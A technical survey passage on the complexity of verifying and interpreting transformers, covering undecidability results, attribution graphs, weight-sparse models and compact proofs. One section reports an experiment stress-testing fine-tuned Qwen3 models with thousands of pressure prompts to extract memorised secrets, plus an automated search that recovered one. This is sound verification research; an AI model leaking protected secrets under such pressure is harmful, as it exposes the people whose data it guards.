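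The proof needs finitely many digits for any given prompt. The denominators are powers of $n + 1$, so the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that verification is undecidable for C-RASP, a simple programming language for comparing token counts. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), C-RASP is equivalent to mixed-precision softmax transformers, whose precision is fixed outside the attention computation. Growing precision only inside attention therefore seems to be enough to make the query undecidable.

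### Unlimited prompts and fixed precision

Counting fails on long enough prompts if numbers have a fixed number of digits. The smallest positive number in the standard 16-bit floating-point format is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so one token's share of a prompt with a hundred million tokens rounds to zero. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that such limits on attention make the query decidable, but that it can still be NEXP-hard.

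Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, showed that deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one prompt is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique hard attention, masking and no positional encodings. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same prompts is also EXPSPACE-complete. Unique hard attention is a simplified form of attention in which each position copies information from the single position with the highest score, and ties go to either the leftmost or the rightmost candidate, depending on the rule used.

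An NP-complete query is intractable only if P differs from NP. An EXPSPACE-complete or NEXP-hard query is intractable whether or not P equals NP, because theorists have proved that EXPSPACE and NEXP both contain problems with no polynomial-time algorithm.

The proof starts from a tiling problem. Each tile has a number on each of its four sides, and touching sides must have the same number. The task is to use a given set of tiles to fill a grid with $2^N$ columns and any number of rows, with zeros along the outer edge and a particular tile in the last corner. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete because a row can represent a computer's whole memory and the next row the memory one step later. The matching rules ensure that each step follows from the one before.

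A prompt describes a tiling row by row. Before each tile, it gives the column number in $N$ binary digits, and after each tile it has a separator. With $N = 4$, a row of tiles $t_1$ to $t_{16}$ takes 96 tokens:

$$0000\,t_1\#\;0001\,t_2\#\;0010\,t_3\#\;\dots\;1111\,t_{16}\#$$

The transformer checks this record with a few kinds of attention step:

- At each separator, it looks back to the previous one and checks that the column number has gone up by one, or returned to zero at the start of a new row.
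- In the same way, it checks that the left side of the new tile matches the right side of the previous tile.
- To find the tile in the same column of the previous row, it scores each earlier separator by how many binary digits of the column number match. The highest score goes to separators with the same column number, and the tie rule picks the latest of them. The transformer then compares the two sides that touch.
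- At the end of the prompt, it looks for any position where a check failed and accepts if there is none and the edges and the last tile are also correct.

An accepted prompt therefore exists exactly when a valid tiling does. When $N = 30$, each row has more than a billion tiles. The transformer can find the corresponding tile in the previous row in one attention step by comparing 30 digits. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with $N$, while the computation it checks can use $2^N$ memory cells.

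The shortest accepted prompt can be extremely long. Bergsträßer and colleagues use a machine that counts through every number with $2^n$ binary digits, which takes at least $2^{2^n}$ steps. For $n = 10$, the transformer that checks this computation accepts no prompt shorter than about $10^{308}$ tokens.

The query's complexity depends on how attention breaks ties. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and ties go to the leftmost candidate, the query is in NEXP. Under this rule, a position can retrieve the first tile in its column, but the construction needs the most recent one.

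It is not yet clear how much of this applies to softmax attention with fixed precision. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), softmax in a particular 32-bit implementation matches unique hard attention bit for bit if one score is far enough above the others. The tiling proof still doesn't carry over, because it depends on ties between equal scores. By contrast, *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) shows that with fixed precision, masking and a fixed order of addition, an attention head has finitely many internal states. If a finite-state machine accepts any prompt, it accepts one no longer than its number of states. The query is therefore decidable for transformers of this kind without positional encodings, although the number of states may be astronomical.

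### Answers longer than one token

Language models write text by adding one token at a time and running again on the longer text. If the output has at most 500 tokens and the model always picks the most likely next token, the local query takes at most 500 forward passes.

If the transformer's answer has no length limit, even the local query can be undecidable. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes how transformers that generate unlimited text can simulate any computer program, using the text as memory. Deciding whether a given prompt ever leads to a certain token is then the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for every program. Many such simulations need numerical precision that grows with the text, but *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) claims that existing public models can run any program this way.

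Random choices also make the local query harder. If the model draws each token at random and later tokens depend on earlier ones, the probability of a leak is a sum over a vast number of possible texts. Feng and Stiller prove that comparing this probability with a fixed cutoff, such as one half, is PP-complete for a single prompt. PP is the class of problems that involve deciding whether more than half of the possible cases have some property, and it is closely related to counting. A guarantee for all prompts is harder still, because the comparison must hold for every prompt. If the only random choice is one final draw from a table of probabilities, the local query is easy again and the guarantee is back in coNP.

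### Finite context and rounding in deployed models

A deployed model reads a limited number of tokens and stores numbers with limited precision, so in principle we could test every prompt. The undecidability results don't apply to such a model, and prompts of $10^{308}$ tokens don't fit into its context. But with a context of 100,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible prompts has about 470,000 digits.

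The NP-hardness of the query with a length limit is more relevant, although it concerns only the worst case, and trained models may be easier to check. So far, few tools exist for finding out whether they are. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* mentions only two works on verifying transformers, both about robustness.

A guarantee can take little computation if the system is built to provide it. For example, a filter that replaces every answer containing a password prevents that leak for all prompts, without a search through them. It covers only the forms of the password that it can recognise. By contrast, Feng and Stiller show that it is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete to decide whether a small change to the model can make every prompt safe while preserving a list of useful answers.

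Researchers can test every prompt on a short list. Feng and Stiller trained versions of the language models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to memorise invented secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. They combined eight roles, eight requests, eight output formats and eight kinds of pressure into 4,096 prompts per secret, and ran all of them for 48 pairs of a secret and a model version. In 30 of these pairs, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A random sample of 256 prompts would, on average, miss every leak in 41 percent of those 30 pairs. If only one of the 4,096 prompts reveals the secret, a tester would have to try 3,892 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

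The result also depended on how many prompts the model ran at once. These figures come from running one at a time. When Feng and Stiller ran the same prompts in groups of eight, 31 pairs leaked instead of 30, and 342 of the 2,658 prompts that leaked in at least one run leaked in only one. Repeating the one-at-a-time run in the same order reproduced every answer exactly. The likely cause is rounding, since floating-point sums can change with the order of addition. This order also matters in theory. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that adding numbers from left to right lets fixed-precision softmax attention recognise some patterns that it can't under other assumptions.

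The additional pair that leaked when prompts were run in groups of eight did so on a single prompt. None of the 4,096 prompts made this pair leak when run one at a time, but an automated search that could write prompts outside the list also recovered its secret.

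## Circuits traced for one prompt in a language model

An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal parts of a language model were active as it arrived at the next token for one prompt, and how much each part contributed to the others and to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed a widely used method for making these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Anthropic later released an open-source library for the method, and researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions on the website Neuronpedia.

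The graph takes little compute to produce because the method never searches through sets of neurons. But the graph describes a modified copy of the model that matches the original exactly only on that one prompt.

### Replacing the MLPs

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so a graph of neurons would be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the model's MLPs do. They call its neurons features, but these are internal units unrelated to input features.

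At each position, a transformer keeps a vector to which every layer adds its results. If $x^\ell$ is this vector at layer $\ell$, the units' values $a^\ell$ and the transcoder's estimate $\hat y^\ell$ of the MLP's output are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the MLP's actual output, and a penalty keeps the number of active units low.

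| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Average active units per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

Because a unit can write to its own layer and all later ones, the transcoder merges steps that the model repeats. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder per layer produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen units. The cross-layer version merged this chain into units in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it is misleading if the model actually works through the chain.

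Most of the compute goes into training the transcoder, which researchers have to do only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version of the open model Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so it excluded the easiest cases.

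### Freezing the model at one prompt

A replacement that gets the token wrong half the time can't explain individual outputs, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They run the original model, record its MLP outputs, and add the difference between these and the transcoder's estimates back as constants. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The constants appear in the graph as uninterpretable error nodes.

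They also hold the attention weights at their recorded values, along with the denominators in the normalisation steps, which divide a vector by a measure of its size. Suppose a head gives 80 percent of its weight to one position and 20 percent to another, so its output is $0.8v_1 + 0.2v_2$. In the original model, changing the first position's vector changes both $v_1$ and the weights. With the weights frozen, it changes only $v_1$, and the output changes in proportion to the change in $v_1$.

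After this, only the thresholds of the units are nonlinear. Any direct path from one unit to another consists of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, which combine into a single weight $w_{s \to t}$. The edge from unit $s$ to unit $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

and the edges into $t$ add up to its value before the threshold. If the sources have values 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the edges are 1 and −0.6, and $t$ receives 0.4.

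One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, finds the weights from all earlier units to one target. The computation needed to build the graph is therefore proportional to the number of active units. With 88 active units per token, a 20-token prompt needs about 1,760 backward passes.

Finding the smallest sufficient circuit for one input is NP-complete even for MLPs. The attribution graph avoids this difficulty because it measures how much each active unit contributed, given everything else that happened on this prompt, and a unit's measured contribution doesn't depend on which other units are kept.

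### Pruning the graph and testing it

Even for short prompts, the graph can have millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge by its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

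For example, suppose the output gets ¾ of its input from $u$ and ¼ from $v$, and $u$ gets ⅔ of its own input from $v$. Then $v$ has an influence of ¼ + ¾ × ⅔ = ¾, as much as $u$. The algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, keeps those that account for about 80 percent of the total, and then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way. This typically leaves about 10 percent of the nodes and 0.2 percent of the edges.

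On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to the influential nodes the graph accounts for. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87. Neither graph is necessarily the smallest possible. The method also ignores signs, so two strong edges that cancel each other both count as important.

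To test a graph, the researchers change a unit's value in the original model and check whether later units and the output change as expected from the graph. For "36+59=", the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the units for "ends in 6" made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same pattern, reversing the units for "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91.

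Some of these tests are weaker than they look. Attention stays frozen during the tests too, so the predicted direct effects are almost certain to occur. Only effects that pass through an intermediate unit are informative. Ameisen and colleagues also report that setting units to zero often had too little effect, so they used negative values instead, and that they usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

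Over 20 prompts, the influence of one unit on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first unit. When the researchers disturbed the original and the frozen copy in the same way, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

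### What a frozen graph can't explain

A graph built with attention frozen doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally" because one of its attention heads attends to the token that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the output. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where the graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

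The graph also leaves out inactive units, although the model may produce an output because certain units were inactive. In Haiku, units for "can't answer" are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To find such units, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without this comparison, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive units.

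### Weights that are the same for every prompt

Part of the connection between two units doesn't depend on the prompt. A unit writes to the vector at its position, and a later unit at the same position reads from it. Ameisen and colleagues call the strength of this link a virtual weight:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle.$$

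Here the sum contains everything unit $s$ writes before unit $t$ reads. These are the simplest global weights, and each takes only one inner product to compute. With 10 million units, there are nearly 50 trillion weights, but interpreting them turned out to be a bigger problem than their number.

The vector has far fewer entries than there are units, so the units' directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, three directions in a plane can be at most 120 degrees apart, and each pair then has an inner product of −½ even if the units are unrelated. This is called interference. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a unit that makes the 18-layer model name a game, many of the connected units had no obvious relation to games.

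An interference weight has no effect if the two units it connects are never active together. The researchers sampled 1,000 units and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest 0.0001% of positive weights, a significant proportion connected units that were never active together in the sample. They consider this suggestive but not conclusive, since a larger sample might have contained tokens on which these connections matter. Proving that a connection is never used would require showing that no prompt activates both units, which is a version of the query about whether a neuron ever fires.

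Their remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic from the data:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}.$$

The fraction is the average value of the source, counting each token in proportion to the target's value. A weight of 5 between units that are never active together becomes 0, while a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.5 if that average is 50. The game unit's strongest connections made much more sense after this correction. But the new weights depend heavily on which units were active together, and they miss inhibition, because a unit that always turns another off is never active alongside it. Unlike the original weights, they also depend on the sampled inputs.

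For addition, the researchers could run all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99, so they didn't need to sample. Most virtual weights among units active on at least ten of these prompts were interpretable. Units for sums ending in 5, for instance, received input from units for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Using the complete list, the researchers also found mistakes in the labels they had given units after looking only at examples from ordinary text.

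Outside such small domains, Ameisen and colleagues found global connections hard to understand. Virtual weights omit everything that attention carries from one position to another, and including it would require explaining where each head attends. Different units can also do the same job on different prompts. Haiku completed twelve test prompts with the word "during", but no unit was active on all twelve. Collecting graphs for many prompts therefore doesn't automatically produce a global circuit.

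### Training a model with few connections

One way to avoid interference is to train a model with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as many components as they could, by fixing each at its average value, while keeping the task error below a set limit. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

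One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP has one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which are used in this task. Explaining what these components do on every input would require examining only the other 32. A single neuron in an ordinary transformer has far more connections than these four components combined.

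The circuit for nested lists detects opening brackets and averages the detector's values over the whole context. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 given by one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The model made this mistake even after they restored all the removed components, and ordinary models of similar ability made it too.

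Gao and colleagues took about a researcher-day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied by hand. Their weight-sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and they don't expect these models to match the most capable ones. Keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

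### Splitting up the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition splits an existing model's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, so the parts belong to the model itself and not to a replica. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed looking for simple parts, with as few as possible needed for any given input, and used gradients to estimate which ones were needed. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead switches off random combinations of the parts an input doesn't need during training and checks that the output stays the same.

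Random combinations are a weak test, because they can easily miss a rare combination that does damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore search for the most damaging combinations and train the parts to withstand them. They aim for a strict condition. If $S$ is the set of parts that matter on an input $x$, then every larger set should work too:

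$$\forall\, T \supseteq S:\quad f_T(x) \approx f(x),$$

where $f_T$ is the network with only the parts in $T$. The toy network of six components combined by XOR doesn't meet this condition.

If the condition holds, local explanations can be combined. When $S_1$ is enough for one prompt and $S_2$ is enough for another, their union is enough for both because it contains each set. The same argument works for any list of examined prompts, but it doesn't extend to unexamined ones. The condition must itself hold for exponentially many sets, so the search can find violations but can't prove that there are none.

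Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that their method gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts than transcoders do, and is less prone to splitting one job among many specialised units. The method also applies to attention, where it found parts that span several heads, including some that help determine where the model attends. To test their understanding, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. Their circuits still explain particular behaviours, such as closing brackets, and the model is far smaller than Haiku.

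### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

When researchers explain a model by replacing it with something simpler, the explanation may hold only for the inputs they checked. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers for which they could control exactly which inputs were new.

The models were two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 sequences of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. The task was to predict a closing bracket at least 10 positions after its opening bracket. The models were perfect on sequences with familiar bracket structures, almost perfect on new structures, and right about 75 percent of the time on deeper nesting than in training.

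Attention scores come from two vectors per position, a query and a key. Friedman and colleagues then reduced these vectors in the second layer to a few dimensions, chosen to preserve as much of their variation on 1,000 training sequences as possible. With four dimensions, the simplified model nearly matched the original's predictions on familiar structures but deviated considerably on new ones. A version with eight dimensions failed in some cases at depths of 11 and 12 where the original succeeded. Grouping the vectors into clusters caused similar failures.

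A third simplification, which used no data, gave all of a position's attention to the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the original there.

They also found a gap in code completion. Simplified versions of four-layer models trained on Java matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gap came from an attention head that helps repeat words from earlier in the text. When the models had to predict such words, simplifying this head left 75 percent of the predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61 percent in another language. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so new inputs don't always cause one.

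### Whether complexity explains these failures

Adolfi and colleagues cite these experiments as examples of what one would expect from their theorems. They argue that such failures arise partly because finding a small circuit for all inputs is complete for a higher complexity class than finding one for a single input. Researchers only have the computing power for methods that answer easier queries, and those methods don't guarantee that the result holds globally. They also take the experiments as a sign that worst-case analysis is relevant to real networks.

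The experiments don't involve a hard search, however. Friedman and colleagues fitted their simplifications to training data with standard fast methods. They didn't look for a simplification that would work on all inputs, or measure how long such a search would take. A mismatch between the data used to build an explanation and the data used to test it is enough to produce an illusion, even where complexity plays no role. The circuit of neurons $a$ and $d$ in the small network with three features failed in this way, although checking all eight inputs takes only a moment.

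Friedman and colleagues suggest that the data may be responsible and that the gaps might shrink if the simplification also used examples from the new distribution, but they didn't test this. They also point out that a property can matter for new inputs and still account for little of the variation between vectors. A method that keeps only the strongest patterns would then drop that property even with the right data. The results of the attention simplification are harder to attribute to the choice of data, because it didn't use any. A difficult search can't have caused them either, because the simplification was a single fixed change to the model.

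Complexity theory is more useful for explaining why such failures are hard to rule out. Even checking whether a given circuit matches an MLP on every input is coNP-complete. Friedman and colleagues found the failures because they knew which kinds of input the training data lacked and could generate 20,000 test sequences of each kind. With a large language model, it is much harder to know which kinds of prompt are missing from the training data.

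## Bounds for all inputs proved from an explanation of the network

Understanding how a particular network works may let someone answer a global query about it with much less computation than the worst case requires. In the small network from the first section, noticing that neurons $a$ and $b$ need opposite values of $x_1$ was enough to show that neuron $c$ never fires. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such explanations also help with trained transformers.

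The experiments used 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with one attention head and no MLP. There are $64^4$ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all, and the average accuracy was 99.92 percent. The aim was to prove a lower bound on this accuracy with far less computation than running every input takes.

Each proof combines a program with a theorem. The program computes a number from a model's weights, and the theorem guarantees that, for any model with this architecture, the number is no higher than that model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The explanation of the model guides the design of the program, but the theorem doesn't assume that the explanation is correct, so a wrong explanation leads to a low bound that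 is still valid.

### Checking fewer inputs

The models find the largest number by attending to it and copying it. The attention score rises by about 1.24 from one number to the next, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the one below it. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and all four numbers are that small in about one input in 7,000.

The first shortcut needs little of this explanation. With a single attention head, each position contributes separately to the comparison between two possible outputs. Take the input (50, 7, 31, 20) and some wrong answer. Let $c(t)$ be what the number $t$ contributes in favour of the wrong answer over 50, before softmax divides by the sum of the weights. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the model prefers 50 when the contributions add up to less than zero, and we can rewrite their sum as

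$$\tfrac12\big[c(50) + 2c(7) + c(20)\big] + \tfrac12\big[c(50) + 2c(31) + c(20)\big].$$

So if the model is right on (50, 7, 7, 20) and on (50, 31, 31, 20), it is also right on (50, 7, 31, 20). The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are 87,360 ways to choose a largest number, a last number no greater than it and a third number smaller than the largest. The program assumes the numbers are in the worst possible order.

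This proof shows that the model's accuracy is at least 95.3 percent. It leaves out some correct answers, because the model may be right on (50, 7, 31, 20) even if it is wrong on (50, 31, 31, 20). But it takes only about 34 million operations, compared with 140 trillion for running the model on every input.

These proofs reduce the computation by more when the input is longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, running the model on every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The same kind of proof certifies an accuracy of at least 88.4 percent in under two minutes.

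### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues use the fact that numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so it hardly matters which numbers they are. The program assumes the worst case for these numbers instead of checking each one. The required gap below the largest number varies from case to case but is usually between 1 and 5. Finding the best gaps can take longer than running the network on every input, but the proof only has to list them and check that they work, as with a witness for an NP question.

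| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about numbers well below the largest | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of separate worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Also approximate the attention scores and the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
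| Also use the cheapest bounds on the errors of these approximations | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

(The direct path is the last number's effect on the output that bypasses attention.)

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they use the worst case for each part of the model separately. Suppose one part contributes $10y$ and another $-10y$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. The total is always 0, but adding the lowest values of the two parts, 0 and −10, gives −10. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimum of each. This raises the bound from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same amount of computation. It works because one of the parts barely depends on one of its variables, as expected from the explanation.

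The last two proofs in the table save almost no computation on models of this size. They need less for the attention scores and the direct path, but Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to check the copying step, which still requires multiplying large matrices.

### Why small unexplained errors add up

The attention scores come from a product of four weight matrices. In this product, one pattern, that larger numbers get higher scores, is about 620 times as strong as the next. A program that avoids multiplying the full matrices can separate the strongest patterns from each one and then bound the effect of the remainders. For one model, the remainders change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. Cheaper calculations give much higher limits:

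| Method | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the remainders and measure the result exactly | 1.85 |
| Multiply them and use the largest factor by which the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest stretch factors of the four remainders | 43 |
| Combine the remainders row by row, without multiplying them | 97 |
| Multiply the four overall sizes (the root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 |

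The remainders can stretch a vector by factors of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Multiplying these factors assumes that each matrix's output points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. The remainders look like noise, so their directions rarely line up this way, but the program can only confirm that by multiplying the matrices, which it was meant to avoid. For this model, the row-by-row method lowers the certified accuracy from 63.5 to 29.3 percent.

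Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. They suggest that arguments about what typically happens might have to replace proofs. But the remainders aren't pure noise. When the researchers replaced the remainders' entries with random values, the exact limit averaged 1.31, about four standard deviations below the real one.

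Better explanations give better bounds. Across the 151 models, proofs of the same length tended to give higher bounds when a single pattern accounted more completely for the attention scores. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade an explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

### An MLP that approximates an integral

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to an MLP. Its main model has 512 neurons and adds two numbers modulo 59, which gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. Earlier researchers had found what the MLP computes by running it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, but they had not found how it computes this.

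Yip and colleagues found that most neurons respond mainly to one frequency $k$. Neuron $i$ applies a ReLU to a cosine shifted by an angle $\varphi_i$, and its effect on each possible answer $c$ is a cosine shifted by $2\varphi_i$. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \varphi)\big]\cos(kc + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac23 \cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

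The result is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under the curve.

This explanation gives a bound on the error that holds for every pair of numbers. Yip and colleagues split ReLU$(x)$ into a linear part, $x/2$, which is easy to tabulate, and $|x|/2$. For the absolute value, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, whatever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are, so a single pass over the neurons is enough to compute the bound.

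For the four main frequencies, the error bounds are 48 to 70 percent of the integral's average size, while the actual errors are 3 to 5 percent. The bounds are informative because they are below 100 percent, but they apply to the integral and not to the accuracy of the model's answers. Much of the slack comes from some rectangles overlapping and others leaving gaps. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate by how much without a longer computation.

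They also trained models from different random starting points, for a total of 151. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. These 100 models had 358 main frequencies, and for 295 of them the actual errors were below 10 percent. The median bound for those 295 was 40 percent, compared with 85 percent for a naive bound.

The integral explains the model only partly. It predicts weak answers for certain differences between $a$ and $b$, but the model does well on those inputs too. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker signal in the same neurons at twice the main frequency, which compensates when the main signal is weak.

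### Attempts on language models

All these proofs depended on people working out the mechanism by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes to build them from a crosscoder, a relative of the transcoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of units. If $\varepsilon^{l-1}$ bounds the reconstruction error at one layer, then the bound at the next is

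$$\varepsilon^l = K^l\,\varepsilon^{l-1} + \tau^l,$$

where $K^l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and $\tau^l$ is the new error it adds. If each of 12 layers could double a difference and added an error of 0.01, the final bound would be about 41.

The paper tests this on small language models trained on children's stories, mainly one with 33 million parameters. The bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the new error comes from several units acting on the same neuron. On average, the strongest unit accounts for only 30 percent of the units' combined effect on a neuron, measured by absolute values. Penalising the other contributions while training the crosscoder raises this share to 60 percent with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

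*BlockCert* (2025) applies a similar layer-by-layer argument to larger models, including TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. A computer-checked theorem shows how the errors of the layers combine. But the errors come from recorded inputs, and the limits on how much each layer can magnify them are partly assumed. *BlockCert* therefore doesn't claim a guarantee for every input to a real language model.

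### The no-coincidence conjecture

Nobody knows whether short explanations exist for most of what large networks do. Unless NP = coNP, no proof system has a short proof for every network with a coNP-complete property, such as having a neuron that never fires. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) conjectures that, for one very surprising property, something weaker than a proof always exists.

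The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that coincidences in mathematics that look extremely unlikely always have a reason. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s instead of the expected 10 percent, there should be an explanation.

To state this precisely, the centre uses Boolean circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates, not subsets of a network's neurons. The circuits are reversible, meaning that no gate gives the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit $C$ maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. A random one might have $n^2$ layers of $n$ randomly wired gates, each chosen from the 40,320 possible reversible gates on three bits.

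The surprising property, $P$, is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the outputs behave like random strings, each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of ending in $n$ zeros too, so the probability that none does is about

$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, we expect about 1,024 such inputs, and the probability of finding none is about $10^{-445}$. Some circuits do have property $P$, but for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

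According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, the verifier, that receives a circuit $C$ and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

- If $C$ has property $P$, some advice of polynomial length makes $V$ accept $C$.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept.

The advice plays the role of the explanation. It doesn't have to be understandable to people.

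### Why this asks for less than a proof

A proof system must never accept a false claim, but $V$ may sometimes accept circuits that lack property $P$. Suppose a circuit leaves the first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ without any pattern. Whether an input breaks the property then depends only on those $2n$ bits. Of their $2^n$ settings that end in $n$ zeros, we would expect one on average to give an output ending in $n$ zeros, and the chance that none does is about 37 percent. Most circuits of this kind therefore lack the property, but the centre thinks that pointing out the unchanged bits should be enough for $V$ to accept them. Random circuits almost never have this structure, so $V$ can still meet the second condition.

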